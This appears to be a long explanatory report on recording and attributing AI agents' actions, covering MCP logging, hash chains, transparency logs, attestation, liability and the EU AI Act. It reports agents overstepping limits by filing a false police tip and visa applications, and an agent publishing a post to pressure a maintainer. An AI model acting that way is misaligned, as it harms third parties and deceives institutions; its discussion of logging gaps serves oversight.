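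No single log covers all of Ana's patch. Fixer's session log may be on her laptop, and the companies that run the models may have the prompts and responses. The code host can log only the requests that reach it. The library project has the log of its own reviewing agent.

Each holder also decides how long to keep its part, unless a rule applies. Birkholz and colleagues list rules that set minimum periods from six months to two and a half years, but these cover only certain systems and industries. The log on Ana's laptop may last only until she or an automatic clean-up deletes it. If someone finds the flaw in line 35 a year later, the code host's log could be the only one left.

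### What the Model Context Protocol leaves unrecorded

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. The *client* is on the agent's side, and the *server* offers the tools. The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

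Under the current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a request from Fixer to save a file might look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "save_file",
    "arguments": {"path": "src/empty_files.py", "text": "..."},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
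        {"name": "fixer", "version": "3.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server replies with a result and can flag an error. Neither message has a standard field for Ana, the model, the sub-agent or the reason for the call, and "fixer" is just the name the client gives itself. An access token sent with the request may identify Ana, but somebody has to log that too. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that clients "log tool usage for audit purposes", as the vendor TinyFish notes in a newsletter. This leaves the record with the side that runs the agent.

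MCP lacks a built-in standard for logging, as Duraphe argued in September in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, but the claim that it also lacks one for tracing is a little too strong. According to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version standardized the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, so that one trace can follow a call from the user's application through the server to whatever the server calls next. The project's Python toolkit also produces OpenTelemetry spans by default, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. But requests don't have to include the trace fields, and a span shows only what its programmer chose to put in it.

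The July version also removed session identifiers. A server that used them to group one client's calls in its log now needs either a trace identifier or a code that the server issues and the model passes back with each call.

The Model Context Protocol's Logging feature is also being deprecated. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that mature tools such as OpenTelemetry do the job better and that the feature added work for every client and server. It will keep working for at least a year. Auditors lose little, because the feature only sent messages from the server to the client. The protocol's current version forbids a server from sending these messages unless the client asks for them in its request, so the client can switch the log off, which would make it a poor audit trail.

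The Model Context Protocol maintainers know about the larger gap. Their March roadmap listed audit trails among the problems that companies run into, but they acknowledged in a later post that most of the work that followed went into authorization. The November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes agent identity and delegation a priority but has no item for audit trails, so the March 2027 release probably won't close the gap.

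### Chaining records together

Engineers can make tampering visible with a cryptographic hash, for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same result. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the previous entry's hash and the new record together. Writing H for the hash function, four records from Ana's patch would give:

```
h1 = H(start, record 1)    Ana asks for the fix
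h2 = H(h1, record 2)       Sub-agent saves lines 41–60
h3 = H(h2, record 3)       Ana approves, with lines 41–60 unopened
h4 = H(h3, record 4)       Fixer submits the patch
```

Suppose the company behind Fixer keeps this log and, after someone discovers the flaw, deletes "with lines 41–60 unopened" from record 3 to make Ana look more responsible for the flaw. The hash of the altered record no longer equals h3. If the company also replaces h3, h4 and every later link stop matching. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

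But the company can recompute the chain too. After changing record 3, it can calculate new values for h3 and h4 so that the chain has no break. A laptop can do this for a million records in seconds. Signing each record doesn't help, because the company has the signing key and can sign the new version. Deleting the most recent record is even easier, since the first three still form a valid chain.

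A chain can therefore be used to prove that its keeper altered it only if someone else has a copy of one of the hashes. If Fixer had sent h4 to Ben with the patch, the rewritten chain would end in a different value from the one in Ben's email. Ben could then detect any change made to the records up to record 4 after he received the hash, but he couldn't detect changes to later records or changes the company made before sending it.

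### Proving that one record is in a large log

Checking a single record against the latest hash in a chain can mean working through every later record. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The log's software hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, and so on until one value is left, the root. With x1 standing for H(record 1), and so on, the tree for the four records is:

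```
              root = H(a, b)
             /              \
     a = H(x1, x2)      b = H(x3, x4)
       /      \           /      \
      x1      x2         x3      x4
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log's keeper gives an investigator the record and two hashes, x4 and a. The investigator then takes these steps:

1. Compute x3 from the record.
2. Compute b from x3 and x4.
3. Compute the root from a and b.
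4. Compare it with the root that the investigator already has.

If the record differs by even one character, the roots won't match. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for a log of 1,000,000 records (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). At the common size of 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records in the same order, so outsiders can check that records have only been added to the log.

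The company could still build a new tree from altered records, or give Ana one root and the investigator another. As with the chain, the proof is only as reliable as the source from which the investigator got the root.

### An outside log

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF design for a log that somebody else keeps. It would work like this for record 3:

1. Fixer's company signs a statement that contains the record or just its hash.
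2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which a different organisation runs.
3. The service checks the statement against its admission rules and adds it to an append-only log.
4. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
5. The company keeps the receipt with the record, so an investigator can check both later.

If the company now shortens record 3, the old receipt won't match the new version. The company can register the new version, but it will appear in the log after the submission it supposedly came before. Rewriting the whole history would require the transparency service's help.

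The protection starts only at registration, so if the company waits a week, it has a week to change the record in its favor. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want consequential records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as there is a network connection. They also point out that someone could compromise a transparency service. A system that needs protection against this should register its records with several services and check that the services' records match.

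A receipt also doesn't preserve the record. If the log holds only a hash and the company deletes the text, the investigator can prove that a record existed but can't read it.

### Attestation

An outside log will preserve a false record as carefully as a true one. Remote attestation deals with part of this problem by showing what software produced the record. The IETF's standard description of it is called Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), and it divides the work as follows:

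1. The machine that makes the record measures its own software, usually by hashing it, and a protected key in its hardware signs the measurements. The result is called *evidence*.
2. A *verifier* compares the evidence with the known values for approved software and with the manufacturer's assurances about the hardware.
3. The verifier issues a signed result.
4. The *relying party*, such as an investigator, decides whether that result is good enough to trust the record.

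An agent can also provide weaker evidence by signing its own claims, which shows which key signed them but nothing about the software using that key. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording any case where evidence was unavailable, since an auditor may want to know why.

In their summary, attestation answers "is this record authentic?" and transparency answers "did this record exist as claimed?" The difference matters because each method catches tricks that the other misses. In the table, the attested software signs records with a key that the company can't extract:

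| What the company does | Does attestation expose it? | Does an outside log expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a registered record a month later | Yes, the signature no longer fits | Yes, the receipt no longer fits |
| Destroys a registered record and denies that it existed | No | Yes |
| Runs doctored software that writes false records from the start | Yes, the measurements are wrong | No |
| Feeds false information to approved software | No | No |

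### Two formats for signed agent records

The August draft by Birkholz and colleagues defines a common format for recording a whole agent session, including messages, tool calls, reasoning, system events, and details of the session and the model. Software can convert several vendors' logs into this format. The record is then signed and can be submitted to a SCITT service. Signing needs no special hardware, but producing RATS evidence about the machine would.

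In the February version, the signature was optional, and a script could add it to a finished record. So an investigator would want to know who signed a record and when. If Fixer's company added the signature after the dispute began, it would prove only that nobody had changed the record since it was signed.

Three individuals wrote the draft, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) has much larger backers. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI will host the technical work.

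TRACE produces a signed Trust Record. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) says the record identifies the model that ran, its environment, the class of data involved and the rules that were supposed to apply. The record also covers the tools the agent used. TRACE combines six existing standards, including RATS and SLSA, and uses SCITT to anchor its records in an outside log.

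Special hardware is central to TRACE. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that TRACE uses AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it. This is a feature of server chips, so Fixer could probably produce a Trust Record in a suitable data centre but not on Ana's laptop.

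| | Verifiable agent conversations | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | The session: messages, tool calls, reasoning, events | The model, environment, data class, rules and tools |
| Hardware | None for signing | Chips that support confidential computing |
| Backers | Three engineers, through an IETF draft | OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, under the Linux Foundation |
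| Example of a question it could help answer | What did Fixer tell its sub-agent? | Did the approved version of the model run? |

The formats would work well together, because a transcript doesn't prove which model wrote it, and a Trust Record as described doesn't contain the conversation. It is too early to tell how widely either will be used. TRACE's reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so it could have far fewer users. Several of TRACE's backers sell hardware or cloud services that it would make more valuable. This may explain why they chose a design that depends on special chips, but it doesn't make TRACE a bad standard.

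### What a perfect log still doesn't prove

Signatures, receipts and attestation can prove a good deal about a record, but much less about the events it describes. The promoters of both formats have promised too much. IETF slides introducing the conversation draft offered "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said widespread use of TRACE would let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did".

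The most basic gap is that a recorder can't sign what never reaches it. If Fixer has two ways to run a command and the recorder monitors only one, commands sent the other way don't appear in the log. A hash chain reveals when somebody has removed an entry from the middle, but not when an action was never recorded.

One partial remedy is to log an action before it happens. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that records what an agent is about to do, sends the request to the outside service, and then records the outcome. If the system crashes in between, the action stays in the log as "unknown", so an investigator knows to check with the service. This works only for actions that pass through the system. Zhang also says that complete evidence is not "proof that the provider behaved honestly", and that an administrator with direct access to the database can alter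 the records.

The service at the other end may be dishonest or just wrong. The code host could log that it saved lines 41 to 60 exactly as it received them, even though a fault had dropped one. Comparing that log with Fixer's own record would reveal the conflict, as in the case of the wrong flight. But this check would fail if Fixer's company and the code host agreed on a false account from the start, because both records would be properly signed and registered, and they would match. Registering with more transparency services wouldn't help, since they would all receive the same false records.

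An agent's stated reason is the hardest part of its log to verify because it is also model output. A signature on Fixer's reasoning proves only that the model produced those words, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that visible reasoning may differ from what actually produced an action. In the February comparison, Codex's logs held some reasoning only in encrypted form, which made it unreadable.

Recorded reasoning is still worth keeping, because an investigator can compare it with the logged actions. If Fixer wrote that it would run the tests and the log shows no test run, something is wrong. A false explanation that fits the actions would pass this check. Kühlewind and Birkholz list the alignment of the model behind the agent among the problems their architecture does not solve.

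### Why use a separate recorder, and what does it cost?

Some of these gaps get smaller if the agent doesn't write its own log. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful monitoring data, but can't by itself give outsiders a record that its operator is unable to disown. They want a separate auditing service to sign records with its own key. For Ana's patch, the service could be a gateway, a program that passes messages between Fixer and its tools and keeps a copy. If Fixer has no access to the gateway's log, it can't delete entries, even if an attacker takes control of Fixer.

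MCP's July version made a simple gateway easier to build. A request sent over the web must now name the operation and the tool in its headers, the short labels that come before the message, so gateways can act on them without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers reject a request if its headers and contents don't match, so a client can't label a deletion as a search and still have it carried out. A gateway could log that Fixer called "save_file" at 9:31 without seeing any of the code. This is a good compromise for routine work, though an investigator would need the contents to find out what Fixer saved.

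The gateway's log can also be incomplete. It omits any command that Fixer runs directly on Ana's laptop, so if such a command submits the patch, an investigator will need the code host's own record. The log includes the prompts only if Fixer's messages to the model also pass through the gateway.

A separate recorder is another system to pay for and secure. It adds a small delay to each call and, if it stores contents, gives another party a copy of whatever Ana typed. Somebody also has to decide whether Fixer should keep working when the recorder fails. If Fixer stops, a logging fault halts everyone's work, but if it continues, an attacker can act unobserved by disabling the recorder first. Stopping seems right for payments or public software releases, while a coding agent that works on a private copy can reasonably continue and mark the gap in the log.

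Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a simpler arrangement in which each agent keeps its own log and sends a copy to the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already share. In the case of the wrong flight, the booking agency would hold a copy of the log showing that the traveller's agent asked for economy, and neither company could quietly rewrite its own log later. This requires more trust in the operators than an independent recorder does, and it fails if they collude.

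A small project like Ben's could get much of the benefit by building a Merkle tree of each day's records and registering only the root with an outside service. One registration would cover all the day's records, however many there were. The project could still alter a record until that evening's registration, but not months later, when the flaw in line 35 had come to light.

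## Who answers for the work, and what do laws and proposals require?

Even a good log is of little use until someone reads it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields blank.

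The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces a White House task force statement that puts the discovery of Anthropic's incidents in late September. The article also reports that an Anthropic test model had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them.

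Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. That seems a fair description of what happened, but in Philadelphia a spam filter kept the tip from reaching detectives.

Anthropic could later state which model had filled in the form, on what day and for what task, so it evidently had usable records, but it had no reason to look at them. A label in the text of the tip ("An AI agent wrote this") would hardly have helped, because nobody read the tip. A contact point that software can read might have helped much more. If the program that runs the agent had attached its operator's email address to every web request, and the police site had automatically sent a receipt to that address, Anthropic would have received a receipt from a murder-tip site on 18 July. The program, not the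 model, should add the address, because a model that leaves one contact field blank may leave another blank.

### An agent whose operator stayed hidden

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, knew at once that an agent had attacked him, but he didn't know whose agent it was.

An AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to Matplotlib. When Shambaugh closed the pull request, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his supposed prejudice (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent searched his past contributions for material and accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described it as an agent "of unknown ownership"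 that had tried to shame him into accepting its code.

The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised, called the project a social experiment, and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before the agent published it. A later post by Shambaugh, copied on Longterm Wiki, describes the set-up. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after it published the post, and the operator didn't explain why.

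The agent had a name, a public account and a visible history, but none of these identified the person running it. To get the agent stopped, Shambaugh needed only an address that the operator read, even an anonymous one, but to sue for damage to his reputation he would have needed the operator's legal name. He could have asked a court to order GitHub to disclose what it knew about the account, but GitHub might have had only an email address.

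### The person who submits the work

People who want someone to answer for agents' work usually choose the person who submitted it, the person or organisation that deployed the agent, or the developer. They can also divide the responsibility. The choice matters more in some cases than in others:

| Case | Who submitted it | Who deployed the agent | Who developed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | No person | Anthropic | Anthropic |
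| Post about Shambaugh | No person | The anonymous operator | Makers of several models, and of OpenClaw |
| Ana's patch | Ana | Ana for Fixer, the project for its reviewing agent | Makers of up to three models, and of the programs that run them |

Open-source projects mostly hold the submitter responsible, and in the Linux kernel the submitter must also certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The submitter is easy to find, has agreed to the role, and can stop bad work before it reaches anyone else. The rule also makes the person who wants the patch accepted check it, instead of leaving all the checking to the reviewer. To apply the rule, a project needs a record of the submitter's name, the exact version they submitted, and what they checked.

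The rule becomes unfair when nobody could have done the checking. Suppose a careful reader can review 200 lines of code an hour. At that rate, Ana needs 18 minutes to review her 60-line patch. But if a company's agents write 8,000 lines a day and one employee has to sign for all of them, that employee needs 40 hours to review each day's work. The employee signs anyway, and the company has someone to blame when a flaw appears. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone, because the employee takes the blame and protects the system and its owners, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

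A signature should count for less when the signer lacked the time, skill or authority to refuse. A record of how much work the person signed that day would help show this. If one person approved 8,000 lines in an hour, the company that set the pace should answer for a flaw in them.

### The deployer

The deployer decides what task an agent gets, which accounts it can use and when to stop it, and benefits when the work goes well. Employers answer for what employees do in the course of their jobs for much the same reasons, even when they didn't order the particular act. On this view, the operator of the Matplotlib agent answers for the post despite never commissioning it, because the operator gave the agent the means to publish and then didn't read what it published.

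The record must link each agent to whoever deployed it and show what permissions the agent had at the time. A token that names both Ana and Fixer would be enough for a single company's service. Keeping such a record becomes harder when agents recruit other agents. Srinivasan, a law student who wrote about multi-agent liability for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, points out that a deployer may not know which other agents acted on its behalf. The employer's rule applies only if a principal authorised the action, and in such a chain no person chose the combination of agents that did the work.

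That objection is weaker than it looks, because a deployer can restrict its agent to approved partners, just as a company can set conditions on a contractor's subcontractors or forbid them, even though it often doesn't choose them. The more serious difficulty is that deployers vary so much. Anthropic can pay for the damage its agents do, but Ana has a laptop and can't inspect the model she uses, and nobody could find the deployer who operated the Matplotlib agent.

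### The developer

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him and summarises a Bloomberg report on the gaps in the liability plan. The case for holding developers liable is that only they can correct a model for everyone who uses it, whereas Ana can at most stop using Fixer. Anthropic, for instance, changed how it trains its models in response to its incidents, according to Fortune.

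The records needed to hold a developer liable depend on whether the standard is negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so the evidence will mostly be the developer's own tests and internal discussions. Under strict liability, the developer is liable even if it was careful. The injured person has to show only that the model caused the harm, and the model's name and version and a log of its actions may be enough to show that.

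Either rule can punish a developer for someone else's decision. The operator of the Matplotlib agent spread its work over several companies' models, and each company might have seen only requests that looked harmless. A user can also give a model bad instructions or, if the weights are public, retrain it. The record would therefore have to include what the deployer changed, and deployers may not want to share that information.

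Current US law may also leave nobody liable. The main law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent that acted on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable".

### Several parties in shares

Srinivasan explains why existing rules make it awkward to divide liability when several companies' agents contributed to a harm. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. When an agent picks another company's agent halfway through a task, it has in effect assembled a product that the first agent's developer never specified. Courts can divide damages between several wrongdoers, but only if there is evidence of what each one contributed.

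Srinivasan lists three possible rules for dividing liability. Suppose the traveller who got the wrong flight lost €1,000, and a court finds the company behind the traveller's agent 20% at fault, the booking agency 50% and the airline 30%. Suppose also that the booking agency is bankrupt.

| Rule | What the traveller can collect |
|---|---|
| Proportional fault | €500: €200 from the first company and €300 from the airline |
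| Joint and several liability | €1,000 from either solvent company, which can then try to recover part of it from the others |
| Presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent | €1,000 from that developer, unless it shows that others were to blame |

Proportional fault makes the traveller bear the cost of the bankruptcy, which is hard to justify because the traveller had the least control over the agents. Joint and several liability avoids this, but a company with a small part in the mistake may have to pay for all of it. The presumption also usefully gives the developer of the coordinating agent a strong reason to record every handover, since that is how it would prove that someone else was at fault. The presumption works less well if the developer is a group of volunteers who give their program away.

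A court also needs a way to set the percentages. It could calculate them from the agents' causal contributions, using a formula such as the Shapley value, but the result depends on how one counts agents. Suppose three companies each run one agent, and the harm would not have happened without all three. The Shapley value gives each company a third. If the first company had split its agent into two, both of them necessary, each of the four agents would get a quarter, and that company's share would rise to half. A company could therefore reduce its bill by merging its agents, without making anyone safer. Calculating shares by company fixes this, but the larger problem is that the formula ignores what each party had a duty to check.

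An injured outsider is usually best off turning first to the deployer. The deployer can then recover money from a developer or another company if the deployer's records support the claim. This way the outsider doesn't have to understand the whole workflow, but it works only if the outsider can find the deployer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act calls the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name the *provider*. It calls whoever uses a system under their own authority the *deployer*. Four of its articles bear most directly on records and labels:

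| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
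| 50 | Providers | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and mark generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect |
| 50 | Deployers | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest |

All these duties were due to apply to most systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The agreement kept the August 2026 date for Article 50 but gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

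The logging rules don't cover Ana's patch because repairing a software library isn't one of the high-risk uses. Even for high-risk systems, the logs are meant to reveal risks and help companies monitor performance, not to show who contributed what. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results, which is close to naming a responsible human.

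Article 50 also has an exception for text on matters of public interest. A deployer needn't disclose that AI generated the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The EU thus accepts someone who answers for the text as a substitute for a label. This is sensible if the review is real, but a newspaper that publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day could name one editor for all of them, and that editor would be in the same position as the employee who signs for 8,000 lines.

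Article 50 requires marks only to show that content is artificial, not to identify the operator, so Shambaugh could not have used them to find out whom to contact. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. If the operator ran the Matplotlib agent as a hobby, they would probably have had no duties as a deployer.

The Act covers several agents working together in even less detail. Suppose an employer's agent ranks job applicants and asks another company's agent to check their references. If both are high-risk systems, each company keeps its own log. The four articles don't require the logs to share a trace identifier, or the employer's log to show what the second agent was told. Both companies may delete their logs after six months, unless another law requires a longer period or the system's purpose makes one appropriate. An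 applicant who complains in the seventh month might find no record of either agent's work. Srinivasan sees a similar gap in the Act's approach to liability, which is spread across model providers, system providers, deployers and toolmakers, none of whom can see the whole chain of decisions.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agents. It is voluntary guidance in four parts: limit the risks before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The second part comes closest to addressing the problem of the nominal signer. It advises organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for what, choose the points where a person must approve an action, and guard against people's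 tendency to trust a system because it has worked before. A company that follows this advice will be better able to account for its actions after an accident, but an injured person can't sue a company merely for ignoring the framework.

California's AB 316, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Ana's patch harmed someone in California, neither she nor the company behind Fixer could use the defense that Fixer acted on its own. Each could still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, or that someone else was more at fault. AB 316 doesn't determine which of several companies should pay.

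The federal government has mostly made demands and proposals:

| Measure | Status when announced | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force statement | White House statement, October 2026 | AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | House bill, September 2026 | NIST would write standards and guidelines for securing agents |
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill | Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills |
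| Trahan's draft | Draft House bill, October 2026 | Developers would be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Product liability law would apply to AI systems, and the federal government, states and private parties could sue |

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, and a Senate Judiciary Committee summary covers the AI LEAD Act. Hawley and Murphy's bill resembles a negligence standard, while Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, so each would require a different one of the two kinds of evidence described above.

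The White House called its reporting process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. Immediate reporting also wouldn't have shortened most of the delay in Philadelphia, because Anthropic took more than two months to notice the incident. A rule that also set a deadline for reviewing logs of agents with access to live websites would have been more useful. The statement is addressed to AI companies, so it doesn't cover a private operator like the one behind the Matplotlib agent.

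### Identifiers and handover records

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), published well before these cases, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed making agents traceable through identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would tell the other party that it is dealing with an agent and could lead to further information, such as who developed and deployed the agent. They also considered agents that people run on their own machines, where no deploying company monitors them. Companies that rent out computing power or offer tools to agents could then provide some of the oversight. GitHub would have been well placed to do this for the Matplotlib agent.

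*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) added identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. It also proposed channels for reporting incidents and ways to undo an agent's actions. A reporting channel could have helped Philadelphia's police, and identity binding could have helped Shambaugh. The identity need not be public. GitHub, for example, could check an operator's name and release it only under a court order.

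Coding agents generally already keep activity logs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, so a website can verify that a request came from that product. Agents that use Google's Agent2Agent protocol can publish a card that names the organisation providing them. Such a signature or card would identify a company like OpenAI, but not the customer who gave the agent its task. Binding an agent to an ordinary operator's identity is still mostly a proposal.

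Srinivasan wants the law to require a record each time one agent hands work to another. If Fixer's handover to its sub-agent followed that proposal, the record would contain:

| Required field | Entry for Ana's patch |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Fixer's sub-agent |
| What instructions it received | Write the rest of the fix |
| What it produced | Lines 41 to 60 |
| Which developer built it | The company behind Fixer |

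Much of the technology exists, including OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording agents' actions, but Srinivasan finds that a legal duty to use it is missing. Such a duty would have helped in the wrong-flight case, where the dispute is about what one company's agent requested from another's.

However, the list of fields identifies the developer but not the deployer, the principal or a responsible human. If the Matplotlib agent had kept perfect records in this form, Shambaugh could have learned which companies built the models, but not who was running the agent. A fifth field could name the deployer, but if the operator wanted to stay hidden, someone else would have to fill it in.

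## How much personal context should a record reveal, and to whom?

Many people have good reasons for not wanting a full account of what an agent did for them, although some operators hide to escape blame. Flanagan compares what someone might learn about a traveller in two cases. In the first, they learn that the traveller looked at several airline websites. In the second, they learn that the traveller asked an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and lets the traveller attend a job interview without their employer finding out.

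Web trackers already collect the first kind of fact. The second kind is more revealing because it includes the traveller's reasons, which people give agents to get better results. The airline may need to know about the medical condition, and the agent needs the price limit. But as Flanagan points out, nobody in the transaction necessarily needs all of this information, and the airline doesn't need to know about the interview.

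### What each part of a record gives away

Prompts are the most obvious way for a record to reveal personal information. Ana's prompt mentions her medical leave, and a prompt at work may also contain a client's name or a colleague's salary. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering such text with a transparency log may let more people read it than took part in the conversation. Strangers can also reach a prompt through an Agent Trace record that links to it.

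A log can also contain sensitive facts that nobody typed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an agent may infer such facts while pursuing an ordinary goal. For example, if an agent keeps asking websites for larger text and descriptions of pictures, someone reading its log could guess that the user has poor eyesight. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in its summary, *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, that the ICO's January 2026 report is not formal guidance, so this warning is not a rule.

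Trace identifiers are a subtler problem because they look meaningless. Suppose the traveller's agent sends the identifier "trip-9" to every service it uses:

| Service | What its log contains | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | A named passenger's flight on 3 December | trip-9 |
| Pharmacy | An order for medicine, to collect by 2 December | trip-9 |
| Recruiter's calendar | An interview on 3 December | trip-9 |

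Each of the three services has only its own row. If two of them compare logs, or a data broker buys all three, they can use the shared identifier to link the rows, and the airline's row includes the person's name. Anyone with the logs can use that identifier to reconstruct a task, just as an investigator can.

Delegation chains reveal information about other people. Suppose a company's finance director asks an agent to buy equipment, and that agent uses a legal-review agent before it contacts a supplier. If the supplier receives the whole chain, it learns that the director is personally involved and that the deal has had a legal review, which might help it bargain. A trace identifier that stays in use for three weeks also shows roughly how large the job is, and parent identifiers show how its steps fit together. Kühlewind and Birkholz say people already use similar data from monitoring systems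 to profile accounts and to study targets before an attack.

### Hiding the content

The simplest remedy is a detached payload, where the signed record contains only a hash of the text, and the text itself stays in storage that its holder controls. Kühlewind and Birkholz want formats for agent conversations to allow this, and want records to refer to tools' outputs by hash as well. As with any log that holds only hashes, the record's usefulness then depends on the separate storage.

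A plain hash also hides much less than it seems to. Suppose a company logs who approved each action and replaces the person's five-digit staff number with its hash. An attacker can hash all 100,000 possible numbers and look for the match, which takes a tenth of a second at a million hashes per second. A stronger hash function wouldn't help much, because the attacker tries every input instead of reversing the function.

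The fix is to add a salt, a random value that goes into the hash together with the data:

```
H(staff number)         100,000 possible inputs
H(salt, staff number)   2^128 × 100,000 possible inputs
```

A 128-bit salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying every salt with just one staff number would take about 11 trillion years. The salt protects the staff number only if it is secret. If the company publishes it beside the hash, an attacker again needs only 100,000 guesses. The company should also use a new salt for each record. The same salt and staff number always give the same hash, so reusing a salt would let a reader connect everything that one person approved.

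The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes the same view in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It says unsalted hashes generally don't protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain, a log that many computers copy and extend together. Prompts need salts too, even long ones that nobody could guess from scratch. A manager who had seen a draft of Ana's prompt could hash the draft and confirm that she sent it.

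Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registration shows that an interaction took place at a certain time, whatever the log hides about its content, so even good salting does not hide when an interaction happened. If a law firm's agents usually register 20 records a night and one night register 900, a rival may guess that a deal is close. Registering one root for the whole day hides the number of records and their times, but delays protection against tampering until evening.

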